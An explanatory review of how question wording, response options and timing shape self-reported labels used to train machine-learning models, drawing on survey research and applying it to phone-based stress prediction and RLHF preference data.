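# Self-reported labels as training data: how question wording, response options and timing shape the answers people give

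## What a self-reported label is and how people produce answers

A self-reported label is a person's answer about their own state, behaviour, history, opinion or preference, used to train a machine-learning model. Developers collect these answers through questionnaires or phone prompts, turn them into numbers or categories, and train the model to predict them from other data. They judge the model by how well it predicts further answers of the same kind. Survey researchers have known for decades that people's answers depend partly on how and when they are asked, so a model trained on the answers also learns some of these effects.

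Stress prediction is a typical case. *EmoPhone* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 53,139 phone reports from 282 students at a Korean university, collected in three waves between 2020 and 2022. The students wore a fitness wristband, and an app prompted them ten to fifteen times a day to rate, among other things, their stress on a scale from "not stressed at all" to "very stressed". To test whether sensors can predict stress, the researchers sorted each student's answers by time, trained models on the earlier ones and tested them on the latest fifth. They split the answers into HIGH and LOW at the median of the training data. The best model had an AUROC of 0.627, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen HIGH moment above a randomly chosen LOW one. Guessing would score 0.5. For students whose answers were not used in training, the best single method scored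 0.554.

Nobody in this procedure observes stress directly. The model is trained to predict students' answers and is tested against later answers. A score of 0.627 could mean that heart rate and phone use carry little information about stress, or that the students' answers are an unreliable record of how stressed they were. The score alone doesn't show which. Simon and Chetouani (2025), in *Learning Longitudinal Stress Dynamics from Irregular Self-Reports via Time Embeddings*, did similar work with 48 students at Dartmouth College and call the student's answer "ground truth", the usual machine-learning term for the correct label. Their best model reached 0.491 on a score that runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against misses.

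Instead of asking people how stressed they are, researchers can label a moment by the stressful stimulus they have just applied, or they can measure a biological marker, according to *Stress Detection from Multimodal Wearable Sensor Data* (2025). The stimulus shows whether something stressful happened, and the marker shows whether the body reacted. Researchers still have to ask a person to find out how stressed that person feels.

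### What people report about themselves

Self-reports are easiest to check when they concern facts or diagnoses. If a person reports having health insurance or a diagnosis of sleep apnoea, an insurer or clinic usually has a record that can confirm or refute it. Questions about how often people do something also have right answers, but often no one has recorded them. Clinics log visits, for example, but hardly anyone logs cigarettes or hours of television.

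Momentary states such as stress, pain or boredom leave no record of the feeling itself, only bodily traces that are loosely correlated with it. Attitudes (should divorce be easier to get?) and preferences (how much did you like this film?) leave no record either. Behaviour is only weak evidence of them. For example, someone who says they love documentaries but never finishes one may have misreported.

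Comparing people's answers with records can mislead even when the records are good. In *Background Papers* by Tourangeau, Bradburn and colleagues, a 1980s collection on what survey research could learn from cognitive science, Kent Marquis argued that some ways of making the comparison get the size of the error wrong, and even its direction. For instance, a researcher who looks only at people with a doctor's visit on file can find visits they left out but not visits they made up. Marquis also concluded that forgetting is not necessarily the main problem in health surveys.

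### Judgements about objects, and preferences between AI answers

Unlike self-reports, most human labels in machine learning are object labels, which are judgements about something outside the person who gives them. For example, a worker decides whether a tweet is hate speech or whether a photograph contains a bicycle. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the true value belongs to the person answering in a survey, but to the item in a labelling task.

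When ten people label each tweet, comparing their labels shows which tweets are hard and which workers are unusually strict. Chew and colleagues use such comparisons to split labelling error into parts due to the item, the worker's lasting habits and passing circumstances like tiredness. Self-reports don't allow this comparison, because no one else can report how stressed a student feels at three in the afternoon. A student who habitually picks high numbers therefore produces the same data as one who is habitually stressed. There are more experiments on object labels than on self-reported ones, and a finding about tweets may not hold for stress.

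Preference data, which record which of several AI outputs people preferred, fall somewhere between object labels and self-reports. Developers show a person two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use many such choices to train a reward model, which then scores new outputs. The person is judging objects, but Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) point out in *Position* that this kind of feedback is often meant to capture the person's own opinion. If two raters disagree and one of the answers gives the wrong boiling point for water, the rater who preferred that answer for its accuracy has made a mistake, just as with an object label. If both answers are correct and one is longer, each rater may be accurately reporting their own taste. A dataset that stores only the choice does not distinguish these cases.

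Eckman and colleagues argue that people who collect labels should borrow from survey methodology, the study of how to gather data by asking questions. They and Beck (2023), in *Quality aspects of annotated data*, point out that surveys and labelling tasks look alike on the screen, since both present a stimulus and a fixed set of options. They differ in purpose, because a survey estimates something about a population, while a labelled dataset is used to predict cases nobody has labelled yet. Labelling is also more repetitive, and workers often continue until they choose to stop. Eckman and colleagues therefore offer most of their suggestions as hypotheses, and the labelling experiments they cite mainly concern objects such as tweets. Their argument applies more directly to self-reported labels, because a phone prompt asking people how stressed they are is a survey question, however researchers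 later use the answer.

### Four steps from question to answer

In a 2000 book, Roger Tourangeau, Lance Rips and Kenneth Rasinski set out a standard account of how people answer survey questions. A person understands the question, retrieves relevant information, forms a judgement and fits that judgement to the options on offer. Errors can occur at each step. Tourangeau had already described this sequence in a 1980s collection.

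When a phone asks a student "How stressed are you?", the student first has to decide what the question means. Stress might mean worry, time pressure or physical tension, and it is not obvious whether pleasant excitement before a concert counts. The student also has to decide whether the question is about this minute or today. Time periods can confuse people even in questions that seem purely factual. Tourangeau gives the example of asking whether someone has seen a doctor in the past two weeks, which some people take to mean the last fourteen days and others the current calendar week plus the one before. He also cites a study in which some people misreported whether they had had a birthday "within the last six months", probably because they did not work out which date the phrase referred to.

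The next step is retrieval. The student may notice tight shoulders, remember a deadline, or think of an argument at breakfast, but will not think of everything. Questions about the present moment require little recall, which is one attraction of phone prompts. Questions about the past rely more on memory and are more prone to error. For example, a person can remember two similar visits to the doctor as one.

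The student then has to weigh what came to mind. No fixed rule turns a deadline on Friday and a good lunch today into a number, so the answer depends on what the student compares them with, such as a usual week or how other people in the library seem to be doing. For the doctor's visit, the judgement is about dates. People tend to remember emotionally striking events as more recent than they were, so they may count a frightening appointment from three weeks ago as part of the two-week period.

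Last, the student has to express the result using the options provided. *Towards Deep Learning Models for Psychological State Prediction using Smartphone Data* (Mikelsons, Smith and colleagues, 2017) reports that the prompt in the Dartmouth dataset read "Right now, I am ..." and offered "A little stressed", "Definitely stressed", "Stressed out", "Feeling good" and "Feeling great". A student who feels neither stressed nor good has no accurate option. Simon and Chetouani, working with the same dataset, describe stress as a 1–5 scale and then merge the levels into three classes. At this step, people may also change an answer they find embarrassing.

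In practice, people answer in a less orderly way than this. Eckman and colleagues note that reading the options can lead a person to reinterpret the question, and Tourangeau notes that some respondents choose an answer before the interviewer has finished speaking.

After the student has answered, the researchers choose how to group the answers into classes. *Semi-Supervised Learning and Data Augmentation in Wearable-based Momentary Stress Detection* (2022) uses 5,914 answers on a scale from 0 to 3. Its classifier separated 0, which made up 49% of the answers, from everything else, so the 28% of answers that were 1 were in the same "stressed" class as the 7% that were 3. When the answers are split at the median, as in EmoPhone, a mild answer can fall in either class, depending on the other answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against reading their HIGH and LOW as degrees of severity.

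### Answers made on the spot

In the second step, people can rarely look up an opinion they already hold, the psychologist Norbert Schwarz argues in *Measurement*. They may have plenty of relevant beliefs about divorce without having decided whether it should be easier to get, so they form an opinion when asked, from whatever comes to mind at that moment. Earlier questions and the wording of the current one influence what comes to mind, which is why survey researchers find context effects, changes in an answer caused by what surrounds the question. Some people have no view at all and choose an option anyway, which researchers call giving a non-attitude.

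People construct their reports of behaviour for a different reason. Schwarz explains that memories of separate occasions blend into a general impression unless the event is rare and important. A person asked how often they ate red meat last month therefore estimates instead of counting. They might assume that last month was much like now, which works if their habits are steady but hides any change.

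For some self-reports, people can recall an existing answer, such as their age, a diagnosis they live with, or an opinion they have argued for many times. Momentary feelings can be noticed without any recollection, but hardly anyone has already rated them from 0 to 6, so the student has to come up with a number when the question appears on the phone.

Answering a question carefully takes effort, and people do not always make it. Krosnick (1991), in *Response strategies for coping with the cognitive demands of attitude measures*, proposed that when a careful answer would take a lot of thought, some respondents settle for a merely satisfactory one, which he called satisficing. In the milder form they search their memory incompletely or with a bias, and in the stronger form they skip retrieval and judgement altogether. A student on the tenth prompt of the day might consider only the last few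 minutes, or might tap the same point as last time without thinking. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, had earlier examined the idea with data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, and tied the behaviour to questions that demand much thought and motivation.

Later work broadly supports this account. Eckman and colleagues cite eye-tracking studies in which respondents did not read every option in a list, and other studies in which they tended not to read instructions. Tourangeau's (2018) review of the field, *The survey response process from a cognitive viewpoint*, treats satisficing as a useful supplement to the four steps, because his own approach had neglected motivation. This is a problem for anyone training a model, because the dataset records a 4 the same way whether or not the respondent thought about it.

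### True value and error

Survey statisticians describe all these departures with one equation:

Y = T + E

Y is the answer, T is the person's true value and E is the error. Chew and colleagues give the example of a respondent who watched three hours of television a day last week but reports two hours on one occasion and four on another. The true value is the same both times, so the difference between the answers is error.

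Self-reported answers can contain both random and systematic error. Random error varies from one occasion to the next, so it averages out over repeated answers. For example, someone whose true answer is three might say two the first time and four the second. Systematic error pushes answers in the same direction each time, so averaging doesn't remove it. Both kinds of error affect a model trained on the answers, but in different ways.

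Reliability is the share of the variance in answers that comes from true differences between people. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) Suppose four people really watch 2, 3, 5 and 6 hours a day. These true values have a mean of 4 and a variance of 2.5. Each person answers twice, first one hour too low and then one hour too high. The eight answers are 1, 3, 2, 4, 4, 6, 5 and 7, and their variance is 3.5. Reliability is 2.5 / 3.5, or about 0.71.

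Now suppose that all four also leave out an hour a day that they watch on their phones. Each person's average falls by an hour, but the variance stays at 3.5 and the reliability at 0.71. The omission lowers validity, the degree to which an answer measures what it is meant to measure, because the question was meant to cover all viewing. A bias that differs between people does more harm than a uniform one, because it can change who appears to watch the most. If each person's bias is stable, asking again will not reveal it, and a reliability estimate from repeated questions will count it as a true difference between people.

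The equation fits answers about television better than answers about stress. When a student answers 2 at noon and 5 at four o'clock, some of the difference may be error and some may be a real change in stress. For opinions, T may not exist beforehand, because a person may form the opinion while reading the question. Statisticians can get round this by defining T as the average answer the person would give if asked the same question many times, with no memory of the previous times. But this definition ties T to that particular question, and a different wording may have a different T.

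## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Two questions that look equivalent can draw different answers from the same population. Survey researchers test for this with split-ballot experiments, in which they randomly assign people to different versions of a question. The groups should then hold the same views on average, so a difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the wording. People who train models on self-reports rarely run this check. Everyone in their dataset has usually answered the same version, so they can't tell from the labels how people would have answered another one.

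### Vague terms and built-in assumptions

*The Science of Asking Questions* (Schaeffer and Presser, 2003), a review of research on question design, reports that people widen or narrow the terms in a question as they interpret it. When a survey asks about "health practitioners", many people think of physicians, because a physician is the typical case, and may forget their visits to nurses. The time period in a question can also change what a word means. People who report how often they were angry in the past year think of more intense episodes than people who report on the past week, presumably because nobody could count a year's worth of small irritations. If "stressed" works the same way, a phone prompt about the present moment and a questionnaire about a whole academic term collect labels for different things, even though both use the same word.

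Schaeffer and Presser describe telephone experiments in which interviewers could depart from the script to explain what a question meant. People then reported their purchases more accurately, though the interviews took longer. This suggests that some of the errors in scripted interviews came from people misunderstanding the questions.

Developers who collect preference data have the same difficulty with words like "helpful". Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, cite research in which raters had wide discretion in interpreting such principles and often judged differently. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, means training an AI system on people's preferences.) One rater may take "helpful" to mean thorough, and another, quick to read. Averaging across raters won't remove a reading that a whole group shares.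 Rewording the material being rated can also change the ratings. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, people sometimes rated reworded versions of a prompt inconsistently.

A question can also presuppose something that is false for the person answering. "How many hours did you work outside in your garden?" has no good answer for someone without a garden. In a subtler case from Schaeffer and Presser, a third of respondents had trouble saying how many servings of eggs they ate on a typical day. People who eat eggs only at weekends have to average over days with and without eggs. Respondents had fewer problems when asked how many eggs they usually had on days when they ate them, but this easier question measures a different quantity. Someone who eats three eggs every Sunday and none on other days should answer "three" to the easier question and a little under a half to the original.

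A question that presupposes a behaviour may also influence whether people report it. "How many times did you do this?" can sound as if everyone does it at least sometimes. One study found that more people reported the behaviour when researchers asked this way, but another study did not find the effect.

### Agreeing with statements

Questionnaires often present a statement and ask people whether they agree. These items are easy to write and answer, but some people tend to agree regardless of the content, a tendency researchers call acquiescence. Schaeffer and Presser report that in American surveys it occurs mostly among people who did not finish high school. Acquiescence fits with satisficing, since agreeing takes less effort than looking for reasons to disagree.

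The General Social Survey tested the effect of question form with a split-ballot experiment in 1974 and again in 1982, which Schuman and Scott (1988) describe in *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments*. In 1974, interviewers asked 698 people whether they agreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women, and 47.0% agreed. They asked another 719 people whether men are better suited, women are, or both are equally suited, and 33.1% chose men. In 1982, the figures were 37.7% and 24.4%. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says, may not explain the whole gap of 13 or 14 points, because the three-way version also offered equality as an answer, while people given the agree/disagree version had to think of it themselves.

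The wording also changed how strongly the answers were related to schooling. In 1982, 54.5% of people with less than twelve years of schooling agreed with the statement, against 24.3% of those with more than twelve, a difference of 30 points. Among people who chose between the three positions, the difference was 13 points (32.7% against 19.9%). Schooling would be a better predictor in a model trained to predict the agree/disagree answers from people's backgrounds, partly because the model would learn who tends to agree. However, the effect of wording on the schooling gap was only borderline significant in 1974 and weaker still in some later telephone surveys.

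Mary Jackman had found a more drastic case in 1973. Less educated Americans appeared more anti-Semitic when she used agree/disagree items, but the relationship disappeared when she used forced choices. Researchers often try to correct for acquiescence by reversing half the statements, so that someone who agrees with everything ends up in the middle of the scale. Schaeffer and Presser doubt that this works, because the tendency to agree may vary from item to item and there is no reason to think that people who agree with everything hold middling views. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, likewise concluded that combining several questions into an index does not adequately solve the problem of wording. They also found that the tone of a word could affect the apparent relationship between opinions and education.

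### Gains, losses and valued words

People also respond differently to the same fact depending on whether it is described as a gain or a loss, or by its good side or its bad one. In *Absolutely relative or relatively absolute?*, Kamoen, Holleman and colleagues cite a 1988 experiment in which people thought ground beef tasted better when the researchers called it 75% lean than when they called it 25% fat. Both labels describe the same composition, so the wording affected how tasters reported their own experience.

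In the best-known experiment on gains and losses, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1981) asked people to choose between programmes against a deadly disease, describing the results either as lives saved or as lives lost. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues repeated this experiment and 12 others with 6,344 people in 36 samples for *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014). The effect of gain and loss wording was one of ten that replicated consistently.

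Whether the answers count as errors depends on why the wording changes them. One explanation is that "lean" calls up pleasant associations and "fat" unpleasant ones, which would make the shift in taste a bias. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue instead that people are responding sensibly to different information. Someone who chooses to call beef "75% lean" may be hinting that it is lean for beef. On this view, the two groups of tasters were told slightly different things, and neither group necessarily misreported.

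A single favourable word can change people's answers. In 1974, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked Americans whether someone who wanted to make a speech against churches and religion should be allowed to speak. For a random half of the sample, they changed "allowed to speak" to "allowed the freedom to speak". Support was 65.8% with the original wording and 71.7% with the new one.

Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues (2022), in *Lack of replication or generalization?*, repeated the experiment with 23,370 people in eleven countries. Adding "freedom" raised support by 2.8 percentage points in the United States, 3.5 in Canada, 4.1 in the Netherlands and 5.8 in Taiwan. In two German samples, support rose by 4.3 and 8.0 points. In France, Britain, Iceland, Denmark, Sweden and Norway, the change was between −0.9 and 1.9 points and not statistically significant.

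Silber and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much people in each country value freedom. The effect was larger where respondents to the European Social Survey put more weight on being free, and where the national anthem mentions freedom. This explanation is plausible but rests on few cases, since that survey covered only eight of the countries. The differences could also arise because 79% to 94% of people already supported the speech without the extra word, which left little room for an increase in some places. Differences in translation are another possible cause, since the Danish and Norwegian versions referred to using one's freedom of expression.

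### Forbidding and not allowing

The most studied wording effect comes from replacing "allow" with "forbid". In a study published in 1941, Donald Rugg compared answers to "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" with answers to the same question using "forbid". Macmillan's textbook figure *It Depends How You Ask* reproduces both questions. Logically, a person who would not allow the speeches should be willing to forbid them, but *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports that 75% of respondents would not allow them and only 54% would forbid them. If these answers were labels for "opposes the speeches", at least a fifth of people would have had a different label under the other wording. Rugg thought the word "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more obvious.

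Schuman and Presser found the asymmetry again in later American surveys. Klein and colleagues' project also covered it, and Silber and colleagues report that it appeared in all 36 samples, across ten countries and seven languages. A meta-analysis of the research since 1940, *Wording Effects in Survey Research Using Meta-Analysis to Explain the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry* (2010), found that the asymmetry holds in general, with an average size that is "quite large", but that the size varies enormously between questions. The variation was related to the complexity of the issue combined with features of the question text, which, according to the meta-analysis, suggests that the strength of people's attitudes matters.

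The usual explanation is that both "yes, forbid it" and "yes, allow it" sound extreme. A person with a moderate view therefore says no to either question, and appears to tolerate the speeches when asked about forbidding them but to oppose them when asked about allowing them. Holleman (2006), in *The meanings of 'yes' and 'no'*, tested this in ten experiments and found that it explains only part of the gap. In her account, people bring a similar attitude to both questions but translate it differently into yes and no. She also found that answers to "allow" questions have less definite meanings than answers to "forbid" questions, so people who give the same "allow" answer differ more in their views.

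Chessa and Holleman (2007), in *Answering attitudinal questions*, estimated the parameters of a mathematical model from answers to "allow" questions and used it to predict answers to "forbid" questions. The model fits if people need more evidence before they commit to an answer about forbidding, and it also predicts how long they take to respond. The extra evidence needed varies with the person and the issue, so a developer can't convert "forbid" labels into "allow" labels by adding a fixed correction.

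The verb may also affect how much people change their opinions afterwards. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in which a total of 655 people received arguments for and against practices such as euthanasia and barbecuing in public parks. Participants who considered whether to forbid the practice moved further from their initial opinion than those who considered whether to allow it.

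### When wording matters little

Wording matters least when a person already knows the answer. Someone who has held one job since leaving school can give its starting date however the question is phrased, while someone with a complicated work history has to work out when each job began. Schwarz (2003), in *Self-Reports in Consumer Research*, reports that respondents ignore the hints in the response options when the behaviour is highly regular or they remember it well. His evidence concerns response options, but the same should apply to wording, since in both cases people look for clues in the questionnaire when they don't know the answer.

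Firmly held opinions probably offer similar protection, though the evidence, mainly from the forbid/allow meta-analysis, is less direct. The "freedom" experiment is also consistent with this. In the countries where the word had an effect, the effect was smaller among highly educated people. Silber and colleagues suggest that these people had thought of free speech without the reminder.

Comparisons often stay much the same when a change of wording shifts the percentages. Between 1974 and 1982, the share of Americans who thought men better suited to politics fell by 9.3 points on the agree/disagree version of the question and 8.7 on the three-way version. Countries with high support for the anti-religious speech when the question omitted the word "freedom" also tended to have high support when it included the word (the correlation was 0.90). A developer who needs only a ranking or a trend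 can therefore worry less about wording, provided it stays the same throughout. But wording can also change comparisons, as the results on schooling show.

### Rewording the question to suit the algorithm

If wording shifts answers, developers could choose wording that makes people's answers fit the algorithm that will learn from them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this by asking participants to choose between pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long, that a simulated delivery vehicle could take across a grid. The researchers had first taught participants the reward function, which is the set of points the vehicle gained or lost for each event, such as collecting a coin or hitting a sheep. An algorithm then tried to recover the reward function from the participants' choices alone, and the researchers could check the result because they knew the correct points.

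The algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose before it can infer points from their choices. The most common assumption is that people add up the points within each path and prefer the higher total. Another is that they judge the decisions and prefer the path with less regret, which is the number of points lost by not making the best possible moves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also consider the change in expected outcome, which is the points collected on the path plus the points expected from where the vehicle ends up, minus the points expected from where it started.

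Suppose the vehicle loses 1 point for each move, gains 1 for each coin, which it can collect only once, and gains 50 for reaching the goal. It starts five moves from the goal, so the best it can score is 50 − 5 = 45. On path A, it makes three moves, collects two coins and ends six moves from the goal. On path B, it makes three moves straight towards the goal and ends two moves away.

- Total reward is −3 + 2 = −1 for A and −3 for B, so A is better.
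- The best final score still possible is −1 + 44 = 43 after A and −3 + 48 = 45 after B. Regret is therefore 2 for A and 0 for B, so B is better.
- Change in expected outcome is 43 − 45 = −2 for A and 45 − 45 = 0 for B, so B is again better.

People do not choose perfectly consistently, so the algorithm works with probabilities:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The score is the total reward, the change in expected outcome, or the negative of the regret. With these numbers, people would choose A 88% of the time if they judged by total reward and B 88% of the time if they judged by regret. If people choose B because it is better driving, an algorithm that relies on total reward will wrongly infer that something along path B earned more points than the coins did.

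Regret and change in expected outcome always agree when every move has a certain result, but they can differ when luck is involved. For example, buying a lottery ticket is usually a poor decision, even for the winner. Regret reflects that poor decision, while change in expected outcome reflects the prize.

In the main wording experiment, three groups of nine people labelled the same 450 pairs, with each person in a group labelling 50. One group answered a neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?" Another answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which the researchers hoped would direct attention to total reward. The third answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which they intended to encourage people to judge by regret. In a follow-up with ten people per group, the researchers added tunnels that moved the vehicle to a random place, and tried "Which path do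 you prefer to start with?" to encourage people to judge by the change in expected outcome.

The researchers also tested two stronger interventions. The first displayed each path's total reward or regret next to it, which is possible only when the correct points are already known. The second trained people to calculate total reward or regret and choose by it. In a further version, people then applied this training to a new game. The table gives the percentage of choices that matched each rule.

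| What the researchers changed | Rule they aimed for | Control group | Changed group | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Total reward | 54.8 | 65.2 | Yes |
| Question | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 | No |
| Question, with tunnels | Change in expected outcome | 67.8 | 69.4 | No |
| Question, with tunnels | Regret | 65.9 | 61.2 | No |
| Information shown | Total reward | 48.6 | 75.3 | Yes |
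| Information shown | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 | Yes |
| Training | Total reward | 53.7 | 75.5 | Yes |
| Training | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 | Yes |
| Training, new game | Total reward | 60.0 | 86.3 | Yes |
| Training, new game | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 | No |

Rewording the question moved people significantly towards total reward but not towards regret, perhaps because their answers to the neutral question already fitted regret fairly well. In the tunnel game, the "start with" question had the unintended effect of shifting choices significantly towards regret, according to a measure based on the probabilities above.

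These are small experiments. The researchers excluded 33 of the 60 people in the main wording experiment, mostly for not understanding the game well enough or not paying attention. The significance tests also treated each person's 50 choices as separate observations, so the results could partly reflect who happened to be in each group.

The researchers worked out how a vehicle would drive if it followed each learned reward function, then scored that driving with the correct points. In the main wording experiment, both reworded questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral question, even though the question about decision-making had barely changed people's choices. With tunnels, the "start with" question helped, and the decision-making question helped only when there was plenty of data. The researchers judged these differences from graphs and did not test them for statistical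 significance.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the question and rater training as tools for alignment. They aim to change how people express their values, not the values themselves, so that the algorithm interprets people's choices correctly. Even with a perfect description of how people naturally choose, developers might prefer answers that follow a simpler rule, because algorithms can learn from them more easily. They expect the approach to help most with long interactions. But language-model developers mostly collect preferences between single answers, where the different assumptions about how people choose largely coincide.

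One objection is that this makes the data more consistent but not more accurate. People who learn a rule and follow it will produce labels that fit the rule, whether or not it reflects what they want. In the training experiment, people who had learned about total reward answered "which path has the highest score so far?", which is a sum, instead of a question about preference. When asked afterwards how often they agreed that the higher-scoring path was the better one, they gave an average of 4.2 on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). People who had learned the regret rule gave an average of 6.3.

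Training people on total reward made their choices match the rule much more often, but the algorithm still learned a poor reward function from those choices. The researchers traced this at least partly to missing comparisons between paths that reached the goal early and paths that did not. The results improved when they added 50 artificial comparisons of this kind.

The driving scores answer the objection within the game, because they compare the learned points with the correct ones. But developers who ask people which of two AI answers is more helpful have no correct points to compare against. If they reword the question and people's choices fit the algorithm's assumption better, they still need other evidence that the resulting model is closer to what people want.

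## How the response options change the answer

Researchers can leave the wording of a question alone and still change the answers by changing the options below it. Schwarz, Hippler and colleagues (1985), in *Response scales*, asked 132 German adults how many hours of television they watched a day. One group chose from a scale of low values and the other from a scale of high values. Schwarz (1988), in *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors*, gives the full results:

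| Low-value scale | % | High-value scale | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4 | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5 |
| ½ to 1 hour | 17.7 | 2½ to 3 hours | 23.4 |
| 1 to 1½ hours | 26.5 | 3 to 3½ hours | 7.8 |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 14.7 | 3½ to 4 hours | 4.7 |
| 2 to 2½ hours | 17.7 | 4 to 4½ hours | 1.6 |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2 | More than 4½ hours | 0 |

On the low-value scale, 16.2% of people (11 of 68) reported more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% (24 of 64) on the high-value scale. With samples this small, the true gap could be anywhere from about 7 to 36 percentage points. Later experiments with American students also found large gaps.

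### What people infer from a scale

Hardly anyone can count the hours of television they watch, so people estimate, using the scale as a guide. According to Schwarz, they assume that the researcher knows how people behave and has built the scale to match, so the middle options look typical and the end options look unusual. Someone who considers herself an average viewer will tend towards an hour or two on the low-value scale and three or more on the high-value one. The scale only partly determines the answer, since most people given the high-value scale still chose its lowest option.

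Embarrassment could produce the same pattern, if people avoid options that make them look like extreme viewers. To separate the two explanations, Schwarz and a colleague asked American undergraduates about their own weekly viewing, a close friend's, or a typical student's. Embarrassment should matter most when people describe themselves, but the students relied on the scale more when they knew less about the person. The scale changed the share of answers above ten hours by 32 percentage points for the students themselves, 37 for a close friend and 58 for a typical student.

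Memory and attention also affect how much the response scale influences answers. Among students who paid little attention to their own behaviour and feelings, 51% reported more than ten hours on the high-value scale and 13% on the low-value one. The scale had no significant effect on students who paid a lot of attention to themselves. How much students cared about others' opinions of them made no difference, although Schwarz says it might with more threatening questions. In a later review, Schwarz reports that the scale influenced older adults more than younger ones when they estimated mundane things, such as how often they bought birthday presents, but less when they reported physical symptoms, which older people tend to monitor.

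The range can also change what people think the question means. When researchers asked how often people felt "really irritated", some saw options from "several times daily" to "less than once a week", and others saw options from "several times a year" to "less than once every three months". The first group later described milder irritations than the second, presumably because serious ones rarely happen several times a day. A developer who asks about stress with a scale of daily frequencies may therefore collect reports of minor hassles, even if the question never mentions them.

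People who read the answers also use the scale to judge what counts as a lot. In one test, practising doctors considered a fictitious patient who vomited twice a week. They were more likely to say the patient needed medical attention when the patient had reported this on a low-value scale, where twice a week looks like a lot.

### What a classifier for heavy viewers would learn

Suppose a developer defines a heavy viewer as someone who watches more than two and a half hours a day, and collects labels from 1,000 people. At the rates in the German study, the low-value scale would produce 162 heavy viewers and the high-value scale 375. With no other information about these people, the developer's best estimate of each person's chance of being a heavy viewer would be 16% using the low-value scale and 38% using the high-value scale.

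Suppose a model reproduces the low-value labels perfectly, and the developer tests it on the labels the same people would have given for the same viewing on the high-value scale. Even if all 162 people it labels as heavy viewers are among the 375 labelled that way on the high-value scale, it misses the other 213. Its accuracy is therefore at most 78.7%, and it finds at most 43% of the people labelled as heavy viewers.

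The scale shifts answers more for people who remember the behaviour poorly, so the developer can't fully correct for it by moving the cut-off. This uneven shift can also change which characteristics predict the label. Schwarz reports that age differences in eating red meat looked minor on a low-value scale and pronounced on a high-value one. A model trained on the high-value answers would give age more weight.

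Splitting the answers at the median, as the EmoPhone researchers did with stress, doesn't solve the problem either. On the high-value scale, 62.5% of people chose the lowest option, so no cutoff can separate the lighter half of viewers from the heavier half. Schwarz recommends leaving out the options and asking for a number in a stated unit, such as hours per day. People still make errors, but no scale influences their answers.

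### The number of points and their labels

Many self-reports use rating scales instead of frequencies, so the developer has to decide how many points to offer. Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues (1991), in *Rating Scales*, cite earlier research that favours about seven points, based on how reliable the answers are, what share of people are undecided and how well people can tell the points apart. They also cite a finding that scales are more reliable when every point has a verbal label than when only the ends do.

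Adding an option at one end of a scale can change how people use the existing options, because some people avoid the most extreme option, whatever it is called. If a developer adds "extremely stressed" above "very stressed", more people may choose "very stressed" than before, now that it is no longer the end of the scale. Labels from the old and new versions are then not comparable, even for the options they share.

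The numbers printed beside the labels can also affect people's answers. Schwarz and colleagues asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life, on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". The scale ran from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to +5 for the rest. Of those given the 0 to 10 scale, 34% chose the midpoint or lower, compared with 13% of those given the −5 to +5 scale. When both versions were converted to a scale from 0 to 10, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3, respectively.

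The researchers think that the numbers changed what people took "not at all successful" to mean. The phrase suggests an absence of success next to a 0, but failure next to a −5. A dislike of giving oneself negative scores seems less likely to explain the effect, because the numbers had a similar effect in a second experiment, in which 101 students rated their parents anonymously. In a third experiment, students read other people's answers and guessed how many exams each person had failed. They guessed an average of 1.73 for someone who had chosen −3 and 0.91 for someone who had chosen the equivalent 2.

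A developer who combines two datasets by adding 5 to every answer on the −5 to +5 scale would therefore be mixing answers to different questions. The numbers also affect how much the labels vary, and so how much there is to predict. If most people consider themselves fairly successful, a scale with negative numbers concentrates their answers in its upper half.

### Midpoints, "don't know" and lists

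A middle option lets people with balanced views report them accurately, but it also lets people answer without much thought. Developers who collect preferences between AI answers face the same trade-off when deciding whether to allow ties. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, allowed them, and the combined judgement of three workers was "equal" for 30.9% of pairs. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, left ties out to discourage noncommittal answers and make people look harder for differences.

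Wang and colleagues scored preferences from −3 to 3, without a 0, but ties came back when they averaged the three most similar judgements for each pair. If two people slightly preferred the first answer and one slightly preferred the second, the average was −1/3, which rounds to 0. The average rounded to 0 for 22% of pairs, and the researchers excluded these from training. The two projects used different AI answers and different workers, so comparing them does not show how much the tie option itself matters.

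Offering a "don't know" option involves a similar trade-off. If the option is missing, people who have no opinion pick an answer anyway, because respondents generally assume that they have to choose from the listed options, as *Response alternatives* (1990) explains. But including it may let people opt out when they could have answered with some effort. Older people answer "don't know" and "no opinion" more often than younger people, according to Schwarz, and researchers do not know why. A developer who discards these answers will therefore lose a larger share of older people than of younger people from the training data.

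In a "select all that apply" list, an empty box may mean that the item does not apply, that the person was unsure, or that they stopped reading. If a health app treats every empty box as a "no", its training data will include people who have a symptom but are labelled as not having it. Separate yes/no questions require an answer about each symptom.

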